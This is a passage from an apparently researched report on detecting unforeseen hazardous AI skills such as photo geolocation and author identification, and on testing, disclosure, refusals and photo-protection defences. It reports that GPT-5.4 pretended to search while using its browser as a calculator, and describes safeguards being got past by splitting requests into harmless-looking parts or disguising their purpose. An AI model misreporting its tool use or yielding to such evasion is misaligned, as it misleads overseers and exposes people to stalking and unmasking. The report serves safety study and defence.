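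The next step is to look at the ten prompts with the highest probabilities. The worst prompt in 1,000 is usually worse than the worst in 100, and the researchers extend this trend to much larger numbers. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the share of prompts S(ψ) that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

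Here a and b are constants fitted to the ten prompts. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts. The researchers then convert that score back into a probability.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

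A factor of ten is a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1% the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast is still much more informative than knowing only that the model refused every test prompt. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk could be high even when no single prompt reliably produced a harmful answer. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

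The test was easier for the method than real use would be, because the small and large sets of prompts came from the same source and no simulated user changed tactics after a refusal. More importantly for unexpected skills, the researchers had to choose the substances and define a harmful answer before they could measure anything. A developer could have used the method to forecast how often o3 would locate a private home, but only if they already suspected that it might.

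Newer work has the same limitation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical, but it still estimates the chance of a specified harmful output. Testers can also search for the prompts that cause the worst failures, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this reveals where a model fails and not how often users will run into the failure.

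### Replaying real conversations

This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts resemble ordinary use. Usually they don't, because testers write prompts to probe particular dangers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make test prompts more realistic. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for bad behaviour.

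The company tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast how often its models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools, and the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Some errors were much larger. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and did so 21 times as often as they had forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product.

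Replaying conversations cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and behaviour at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million messages. The method would also have been poorly suited to finding the skills described in the earlier sections. Williams and colleagues looked for misbehaviour by the model, whereas a model that correctly locates a photo is doing what its user asked. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which probably removed most uploaded photos.

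Old conversations also contain only what people thought to ask an older model. Few people will keep asking a chatbot to work out where their photos were taken if it rarely succeeds, so such requests may be rare in the records just before a better model arrives. OpenAI acknowledges that past use may be a poor guide after a new tool or a major product change.

Testing is also harder for outsiders because, OpenAI says, developers usually cannot share users' private conversations. As a substitute, the company tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the company's own recent data. That is accurate enough to compare models roughly, but the chats are too old to show what people ask of new features.

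### Users who search with a purpose

Users choose prompts to get a particular result, so someone trying to find an address from a photo will rephrase the question, crop the photo and try another picture. Users also copy each other. If a popular post raises the frequency of a request from one in 100,000 prompts to one in 1,000, a forecast based on the earlier rate will be a hundred times too low.

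Users also far outnumber testers. Twenty people who test a model full time for 20 working days spend 3,200 hours on it. If a million people try it for five minutes each on its first day, they spend about 83,000 hours. They bring photos, languages and professional problems that the testers do not have. Most of those hours go on ordinary requests, so the comparison exaggerates how much searching users do, but only one user has to notice a hazardous skill and post about it.

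Testers can also see a skill without recognising it as hazardous. If a model names the beach in a tester's holiday photo, for example, the tester may just find the answer helpful. If testers recognise a harmful skill only one time in ten that it appears, their chance of catching it in 10,000 prompts in the opening example falls from 9.5% to about 1%. The upper limit given by the rule of three also rises tenfold, so 10,000 tests in which testers notice nothing hazardous would be consistent with up to 300,000 occurrences in 100 million prompts.

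OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) suggests how testing could miss a hazardous skill. It describes the models' ability to crop and transform images as they reason, and reports that outside testers had conversations involving images and judged which model's answer was least safe. OpenAI separately tested whether the models would refuse to identify a person in a photo, but the card's chapter on safety tests does not mention working out where a photo was taken. The card does not show whether the testers saw this skill and thought it harmless or never tried it.

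### When only one person knows the answer

Some skills are hard to test because the tester cannot tell whether the model is right. When Claude named Kelsey Piper as the writer of an unpublished column, only she and anyone she had shown it to could tell that the answer was correct and not just a confident guess.

To check whether a model can identify writers from unpublished text, testers could use their own drafts. But if they have published little, the model will probably fail, and they may conclude that it lacks the skill. Ten tests on well-published writers would be more informative than 10,000 on people who have published little. If the model could name a fifth of well-published writers from their private drafts, testing one draft from each of ten such writers would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

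A developer could therefore have paid a small group of journalists, novelists and academics to run the test on their own drafts. This would have cost little, but someone had to think of the test first. Hal Daumé III could run his much larger test because he had kept thousands of confidential reviews and knew who wrote them. Few people have a collection like that, and it is difficult to share because the reviewers were promised anonymity, which is also why the reviews are useful for the test.

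The lack of known answers is a smaller problem for the other skills. For example, anyone can test geolocation with photos from their own phone, because they know where they took them. The problem helps explain why author identification came as a surprise, but it does little to excuse testers for missing geolocation.

### A few days with an unfinished model

Outside testers often have very little time. The EU's code of practice says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected more examples from system cards and testers' reports:

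| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list is a rough guide, because miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and spot-checked it, and it covers only cases where someone published the time. OpenAI's card confirms the figure for o3, though METR described the same work as taking three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch.

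According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. The research group Apollo, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Finding a skill that nobody has listed requires a new test almost by definition, so testers on a short deadline tend to look for dangers they already know. The developer's own staff have more time, but they are more likely to share the assumptions behind the existing tests.

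Besides delaying release, a longer testing period can mean starting on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training is complete, which the developer may change considerably before release. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early versions and the final candidates. Strictly, a bound from the rule of three applies only to the version tested. If later training improves a skill, thousands of earlier failures provide little evidence about the released model.

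One remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could follow a model as it changes instead of testing one early copy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, and that METR ran the first trial of this arrangement in March 2026.

Testers would also have to keep track of the product built around the model. A developer may finish testing a model and only later connect it to a search engine, a browser or a user's files. The product may even supply the answer to a question, as ChatGPT did when it gave o3 the approximate location of its user's home. Testing the model alone through an API would not have found that leak, however many prompts the testers had tried.

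## What happens once a skill has been found

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the company privately, waits for a fix and then publishes the finding. This routine fits hazardous skills poorly. The model is doing what its user asked, so there may be nothing to repair, and other companies' models often have the same skill.

### Where a finder can report it

The quickest way to disclose a newly found skill is to post about it publicly. This is how most people learned that o3 could work out where photographs were taken and that Claude could identify Kelsey Piper. A post warns many people at once, but it can also give the idea to people who had never thought of using a chatbot to find someone.

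Someone who finds such a skill can also write to the developer, as Staab and colleagues did before publishing their work on personal details. This gives the developer time to act, but the public may never hear of the report.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, mostly cover problems other than unexpected hazardous skills. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023, it excluded the content of the model's answers and sent such reports to a separate form. OpenAI and Anthropic later paid for ways around their safeguards on biological weapons, which both companies already listed as a danger.

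Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect cases from many companies. They mainly record harm or near misses, so a skill may not appear there until someone has misused it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models. It also calls on developers to accept reports about a wide range of problems and to promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Without that promise, a researcher who tests a model for harmful uses may lose access for breaking its terms of service. The paper also proposes a way to pass each report to everyone it affects, since a flaw in one company's model may exist in others.

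That last proposal would help with the skills described here. Gemini and ChatGPT could also name some writers from unpublished text, so a report sent only to Anthropic would not have reached two of the companies concerned. But a shared system would need to accept reports of skills as well as malfunctions. Shi and colleagues, for example, state that their work on geolocation identifies a privacy risk caused by what models can do, not a conventional vulnerability that calls for coordinated disclosure.

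Whoever finds a skill also has to decide how much detail to publish. Lermen and colleagues described their account-linking attack only in outline, and withheld the agent, its exact prompts and its tool settings. Withholding these details makes the attack harder to copy, but also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. It probably delays a capable attacker only briefly, since the agent was built from models already on sale.

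### What the law requires developers to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
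- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the kind of harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers some cases of stolen weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers. Members of the public can report these incidents too.

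Both laws are mainly concerned with events, whereas a newly found skill is only a possibility. Applied to the skills in this report's earlier cases, the definitions would probably work out like this:

| What happens | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Users find that a model can locate photos, with no known harm | No | No |
| A stalker uses the skill to find and kill someone | Probably | No |
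| An employer uses a model to unmask a whistleblower | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| Attackers use a newly found skill to kill 60 people with a biological weapon | Yes | Yes |

The EU code comes closest to covering the skill itself. Developers that have signed it must update their report on a model if new evidence seriously undermines the case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A new skill in biology could trigger this duty, but geolocation would do so only if the developer had decided that loss of privacy was a systemic risk.

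### How developers responded

OpenAI responded to the o3 episode in a statement to TechCrunch, published in *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing 'reverse location search' from photos* (2025). The company defended the skill, saying that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and finding places in an emergency, and did not promise to remove it. It also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse.

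Later models refuse some location requests. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave a usable answer to only 29% of direct requests for a photo's coordinates, and that GPT-5 also turned down many requests. Both models answered more often when the researchers asked for an address instead. These results do not show that the o3 episode caused the refusals, because the researchers did not test earlier models the same way.

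More than 94% of the refusals still described the clues to the location and left out only the final answer. A person could take those clues to a search engine or another model. When Wang and colleagues disguised the purpose of their requests, both models answered every time, with an average error of about 20 km.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) included tests of whether the model refused requests for personal data. These tests are useful for checking the safeguard, but they don't measure how well the model can find the data. A model that refuses 95% of requests could still find people's homes accurately when it answers the other 5%.

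Claude Fable 5.2 refused some requests to identify authors. Anthropic replied to Li about the related problem of its published interviews, but the reply did nothing to make the transcripts harder to trace.

### A case where the fix came first

A discovery in biology shows how disclosure can work when somebody can fix the problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) showed that publicly available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. The Microsoft-led team worked entirely on computers and did not make any of the proteins.

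Researchers found a weakness in screening software in 2023 and reported it to the suppliers before publishing. The suppliers developed and installed improvements, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers also restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods.

Before the changes, the weakest of the four screening programs flagged only about a quarter of the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 97% of the sequences judged most likely to work. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second is an average across programs and leaves out the sequences judged less likely to work. Since the programs still missed an average of 3%, screening cannot be the only safeguard.

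This approach worked partly because a few suppliers controlled the screening software and could improve it without changing the protein-design tools, which people had already downloaded. Geolocation has no similar checkpoint between the attacker and the victim, so any protection has to come from the developer, who can limit the model's answers, or the person posting the photo, who can change what it shows.

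### Teaching a model how precise to be

A developer can have a model answer some location questions fully, others partly, and others not at all. For example, the model could name a famous monument, give only the city for a photo of someone in a public square, and give no location for a photo taken inside a private home.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, compared several ways of getting models to give an image's location at the right level of detail. They used 1,198 images, and people had marked the right level for each. The three levels were an exact place, a country or city, and nothing more precise than a continent or similar region.

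The simplest method adds a privacy policy to the model's instructions. Another fine-tunes the model on examples of suitable answers. The researchers' own method, called steering, leaves the weights alone and works in two steps:

1. Before the model answers, a small program reads its internal activity and predicts the right level of detail.
2. While the model writes, the program adjusts that activity to make the answer vaguer or more precise. If the prediction is "country or city", it changes nothing.

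The table gives results for two of the four models, as percentages of the answers that the researchers could classify:

| Model and method | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | 47.3 | 43.6 | 9.1 |
| with a privacy policy | 48.8 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| with fine-tuning | 64.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
| with steering | 58.5 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, unmodified | 38.7 | 40.7 | 20.6 |
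| with a privacy policy | 35.4 | 23.9 | 40.7 |
| with fine-tuning | 60.5 | 12.3 | 27.2 |
| with steering | 54.3 | 28.0 | 17.7 |

Written instructions had little effect on Qwen and made Llama too cautious. Fine-tuning protected privacy best in both models, but the fine-tuned models withheld useful detail more often than the steered ones. Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. A third model, InstructBLIP, answered 44% of a set of ordinary questions about images correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 75% with steering. Steering lowered scores by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 tests of general ability.

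The better methods still predicted the wrong level more than a third of the time. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the steering system the correct level for each photo, only 65% to 74% of the answers matched that level.

Steering worked less well on the Californian photos collected by Luo and colleagues. It raised the share of answers at the right level for all four models, but only to between 30% and 44%. A program that always withheld the location would have scored 64%, because 65 of the 101 test photos showed private places. It would have been useless for landmarks but would have better protected people in their homes.

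All four models were small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a leading commercial model. The method also evaluates only the picture, so a stalker and a relative looking for a missing person would get the same answer about the same photo.

### Altering a photo before posting it

People who do not want to depend on a developer can change the photo. One approach adds a pattern of tiny colour changes that people barely notice but that misleads a model.

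Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, designed such a pattern to target clues to location. Image models turn a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. GeoShield has a chatbot describe the photo without mentioning anything geographical, converts that description into numbers too, and subtracts them:

location clues ≈ numbers for the photo − numbers for the place-free description

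It then searches for small changes that make the photo less like those clues while keeping it close to the description. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search uses freely available image models, in the hope that whatever misleads them will also mislead commercial ones.

GeoShield cut the share of Street View images that GPT-4o placed within 1 km of their true location from 7.3% to 1.1%, and the share for Claude 3.5 from 4.9% to 0.1%. For Gemini 2.5 the share fell only from 8.7% to 4.7%, which shows that a pattern can work well on one company's model and poorly on another's. Random noise lowered GPT-4o's share only to 6.9%, so the design of the pattern matters.

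In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a stronger method that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Their program partly rebuilds the user's photo with this model, adjusting the picture at each step so that GeoCLIP, a model that matches photos to coordinates, associates it with a false location. The changes affect features such as texture and style, so they can be larger without looking like noise.

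GeoShift, by Shi and colleagues, instead edits the clues that a person could see. It looks for a distant place with similar scenery, then changes details in the photo to fit that place. In one photo of a ship, it replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and the American flag with an Australian one. It averaged about three changes per photo.

The table shows the share of photos that models located before and after each kind of protection. Wang and colleagues tested their method and GeoShield on the same photos of people in private places in California:

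| Protection | Model used to locate the photo | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShield, original test | GPT-4o | 7.3% → 1.1% | 17.7% → 2.9% |
| GeoShield, original test | Gemini 2.5 | 8.7% → 4.7% | 21.9% → 13.0% |
| GeoShield, later test | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 17.1% | 56.8% → 50.9% |
| Diffusion method | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |
| Diffusion method | GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% |
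| Diffusion method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 3.0% | 61.1% → 46.4% |
| GeoShift | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% → 3.8% | 58.5% → 12.0% |

In the main tests of the diffusion method, all five models placed fewer than 5% of photos within 1 km of their true location. This protects a street address well, but the models still placed many photos within 25 km. Someone hiding in another city from a former partner may need to conceal the city as well. GeoShift did much better at 25 km, although it was tested on different photos, so the results can't be compared exactly.

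### What the protection costs

A photo protected by the diffusion method looks almost unchanged. Three expert raters gave the photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals. The method's main drawback is that it takes about 122 seconds per photo on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 for GeoShield. A website that received a million photos a day would need more than 1,400 such cards running constantly.

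GeoShift took 36 seconds and cost about 6 cents per photo when it used Google's models, which meant sending Google the original photo. Shi and colleagues also tried planning the edits with a model on their own computer, though they still used Google's image editor. Gemini-3-Flash placed 9.3% of the photos edited this way within 1 km of their true location, compared with 3.8% when a Google model planned the edits.

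The larger drawback of GeoShift is that the photo no longer shows what was really there. A changed shop sign may not matter in a holiday picture, but it would ruin a photo meant as evidence of a crime or a war. Removing the clues would be more honest, but it worked much less well. GPT-5-mini placed 10.9% of those photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 2.5% after GeoShift and 17.0% with no protection.

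### How long a protected photo stays protected

A person who posts a protected photo cannot update every copy. An attacker can save the photo and try again with a better model a year later, so protection has to work against future models as well as current ones.

GeoShield's weak result against Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that such patterns can soon stop working on newer models. Shi and colleagues give this as their reason for editing visible clues instead, since a false sign should mislead any model that reads it. However, differences between the tests may matter as much as the age of the model. In GeoShield's original test on Street View images, GPT-4.1's accuracy within 1 km fell from 9.1% to 1.4%. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on images from the same collection, its accuracy rose from 5.1% to 6.1%. The percentages suggest that they used only about 100 images, so the rise may come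 from a single photo, but the original benefit did not reappear.

Ordinary handling can weaken the diffusion method too. Wang and colleagues shrank and compressed some protected photos, as social media sites do, and report that the average error increased. But the share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km rose from zero to 10%, compared with 23% for unprotected photos. A program designed to clean such patterns out of images raised the share to 13%. Wang and colleagues describe this set as 150 photos, but most of the percentages move in steps of 3.3 points, as they would with 30 photos. The 10% may therefore represent only three photos, though it is still a reason not to treat "below 5%" as a guarantee.

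GeoShift held up well against compression. Its weakness is that a capable model may notice that the clues disagree. This happened in 65% of the cases where Gemini-3-Flash still found the precise location. In the other 35%, the photo contained something too distinctive to disguise with small edits. When Shi and colleagues let Gemini-3-Flash name three places instead of one, at least one was within 1 km of the true location for 9.0% of the photos.

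Several photos of the same place make protection harder. If GeoShift moves one to Sydney and another to Cape Town, an attacker who compares them will see that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues suggest giving all photos from one place the same false location, but they have not tested this. Neither method helps with unprotected photos that an attacker has already copied.

### Hiding the writer of a text

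Rewriting unsigned text offers equivalent protection. In Desai and colleagues' tests, it protected peer reviewers better than it protected paper authors, who could still be identified by their subject matter.

The writer loses their own voice, and perhaps some of the meaning. A reviewer who wants to stay anonymous may have to leave out a specialised objection because few other people could have made it, though it may be the most useful part of the review. If the writer uses an online chatbot, the company that runs it also receives the original text.

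Removing names offers little protection against account linking, since the agent built by Lermen and colleagues identified most of the Hacker News users without them. Also removing employers, cities and interests would hide people better, but would delete much of what they had written about. The researchers note that the only reliable protection for older kinds of "anonymised" data was not to publish it. Online communities that stopped publishing posts would lose the conversations people come for.

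### Why refusals stop so little

Refusals work best when the harm is clear from the request itself. Account linking consists of ordinary tasks that a recruiter or historian might also request, such as summarising someone's posts, searching for people with a certain career and comparing two biographies. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking parts. To stop this, a developer would have to judge the whole sequence, which the user may spread over several conversations or several companies' models.

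Even when a request is plain, its purpose is often just as hard to judge. Bellingcat's investigators locate photographs to check claims about wars, and a stalker can upload a similar street scene and ask the same question. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 location requests come from stalkers, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would block 90 requests from stalkers and 4,995 from other people, or about 55 innocent requests for every one from a stalker. These rates are invented, but they show why a developer may hesitate to make a filter stricter. Blocking may also lead a journalist on a deadline to give up, while a determined stalker can rephrase the question and try again.

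Refusals still have some value, but only while the developer runs the model. They stop casual misuse, and a user who keeps rewording a blocked request gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can fine-tune it to stop refusing, or run it without a steering program like that of Chen and colleagues. The developer can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

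For now, commercial developers can still limit access to the strongest geolocation skills. Wang and colleagues considered downloadable models unable to locate photos precisely, so they left them out of their main tests. They did try GeoVista, an agent fine-tuned for geolocation, and found it about as good as Qwen3-VL Plus, which placed 6.9% of the Californian photos within 1 km, compared with 19.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Commercial developers have less control over the skill of identifying people from biographical facts, since three downloadable models could already do this for some of Wen and Li's imitation interviews without searching the web.

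## Searching for skills that nobody has listed

Developers can only run tests that someone has thought of. To look for skills those tests might miss, a developer can have one AI model invent tests for another, let human testers look for anything harmful, or release a model to a small group first and study what people ask it to do. Outsiders can also keep private tests and try them on every new model.

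### One model invents tests for another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", search for the strengths and weaknesses of another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. The search repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks in the collection, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
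2. It proposes a new type of task and writes it as a small program, with instructions, examples and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task. A program marks answers that are clearly right or wrong, and a model judges the open-ended ones. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure mode if it consistently fails.

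With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each. The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal texts. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so there were more tasks left to find.

People recruited online then checked the tasks and judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic marking mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.86 out of 1. It was slightly too lenient, and it matched human marking less often on very difficult tasks. That is a drawback in a search for surprising skills, which may well involve tasks that people find very difficult.

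GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight is doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views, which suggest a block with a pyramid on top. It called the object a pyramid 3 units high, then gave the total height as 5 units. People therefore need to check reported successes before treating them as evidence of a skill.

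None of the examples that Lu and colleagues discuss is a hazardous skill. They also tested the method only on text tasks with a single exchange, and they recommend using it alongside existing safety tests.

### Related and later methods

Several related methods search only within a subject that people choose. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which a model divides a subject into skills and writes tasks for each. For mathematics, it produced 78 skills and over 8,500 tasks. The system then reduces the testing needed by selecting the skills that would be most informative to test next.

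The method in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) starts with a set of questions for the model being tested. A second model studies which ones the first gets right or wrong, writes new questions based on the pattern, and groups the useful ones into types. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for recurring kinds of failure. If a tester already suspected that a model could tell where photos were taken, such methods could help work out which photos it locates best, but they are less likely to lead a tester to suspect the skill.

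*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) builds on Lu and colleagues' open-ended search, but uses it to create better models. The system merges existing models into new ones while a larger model writes tasks and adjusts their difficulty based on how many of the models succeed.

The system discards tasks that none of the models can solve, which makes sense when the goal is to improve models. Someone searching for hazards should keep those tasks and try them on the next model, because a sudden success would reveal the kind of unexpected skill they are looking for.

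### Blind spots of the proposing model

A model that invents tests may have the same blind spots as the model it tests, especially if it is testing itself. Using a different model helps. When Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 propose tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. Many, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo, were more unusual than the tasks GPT-4o proposed for itself. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models to propose tasks.

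But the proposing model only has to produce the question, and researchers had written about geolocation and stylometry for years, so a model trained on the web could probably have suggested both. Supplying the right answers would have been harder. A model can write a logic puzzle along with its solution, but it cannot produce a real photo from a known place or an unpublished essay by a real person. Testers would have to give it private photos, drafts and accounts with known answers, and let it generate tasks that use them.

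Models are also unreliable explorers. *ExplorationBench* (2026) placed ten leading AI systems in artificial worlds whose rules they had to discover. A system's rank in one world only weakly predicted its rank in another (correlation 0.35). In one world, systems that were told the rules scored 96% to 100%, better than any system that had to discover them.

More information does not always help a testing model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports experiments with Petri, a tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. The testing model sometimes drew out less bad behaviour when it had access to a codebase, and transcripts of the other model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit. An automated search that finds nothing may still succeed with a different set-up.

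### Human testers without a list

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system do something harmful. It is open-ended when the testers may look for any kind of harm. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that developers should do this extensively, under these conditions:

- The developer's staff and outside testers both take part.
- The testers use a method that systematically explores the model for new hazards.
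- They have the right expertise and enough time, resources and access.
- The developer promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings or suppress them.
- If the testers find a serious new risk, the developer reviews it in increasing depth and works out how it could cause harm.

Their example of a factor that such testing might reveal is long context, a model's ability to take in a large amount of text at once. A user can paste in the knowledge of dangerous biology that a model lacks, so a developer might be wrong to think the model is safe because it learned little about the subject in training.

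*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 12 companies had promised anything similar in their published frameworks. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks, and a score of 10% means that the framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and the technology company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". None committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

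These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers. Anthropic has also replaced the policy they assessed. The raters and most of Campos's team work at SaferAI, and the raters based their criteria on that team's proposals, so they were partly measuring agreement with their own organisation. Even so, a developer that has not committed to an open-ended search can easily drop it when a launch is close.

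In a more recent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on practice as well as policy, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and four other companies failed. But none of the six measures in that category deals specifically with open-ended searching, so a C+ could reflect good tests for dangers that are already listed.

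*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. Account linking is a good example, since Lermen and colleagues did it by combining several models with a search system.

### Private tests

Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify writers because she kept a set of private tests for new models. Unpublished material makes a test more reliable because the model cannot have memorised the answer and the developer cannot have trained for it. Earlier models had failed the same test, so a pass suggested that the new model was better at the task.

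Popular public tests can also hide differences between models. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compared six coding systems that scored similarly on mainstream programming tests but very differently on obscure programming languages. In one of these languages, Brainfuck, scores ranged from 5.0% to 98.8%. The languages were not secret, so this is evidence for using unfamiliar tasks, which private tests can also include.

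A private test can become less reliable over time. To run it on a commercial model, the owner has to send the material to the company, which may use it to train later models unless its terms or the user's settings prevent this. Writing about the test in public can also spoil it, as may have happened with Piper's.

One person's results are also weak evidence, because people are more likely to post when a model passes a test than when it fails. If 1,000 people each ran a test that a model had a 1-in-500 chance of passing by luck, about two would see it pass. A striking result is therefore a good reason to run a larger test, as Desai and colleagues did for author identification.

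Developers could also collect what users have already reported. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists dozens of relevant posts and papers. "Truesight" is a nickname for a model's ability to tell who wrote a text. One entry is about GPT-4.5's skill at working out where photos were taken. GPT-4.5 came out two months before o3, but the directory does not date the post, so the post may have appeared too late to serve as a warning about o3.

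### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a small group access to the model, then opens it to more people if nothing goes wrong. The group uses the real product, including its tools, and the developer can still change the model before most people get it.

Developers often restrict a model's release because of a danger they already know about. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies judged some models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026.

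A staged release can also reveal unknown skills if the first group is large and varied enough. Suppose one user in 5,000 would notice a particular hazardous skill and report it. A group of 500 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 10,000 would have about an 86% chance. The group also needs to be varied because some skills show up only in certain uses. For example, 10,000 security engineers might never ask a model who wrote an anonymous book review.

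The method works poorly for downloadable weights, because the first group can leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

### Studying what people ask for

A developer can also look for new uses in its records of conversations. Reading private chats would invade users' privacy, so Anthropic built Clio, which shows its staff summaries of many conversations at once. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from such summaries, explains how it works:

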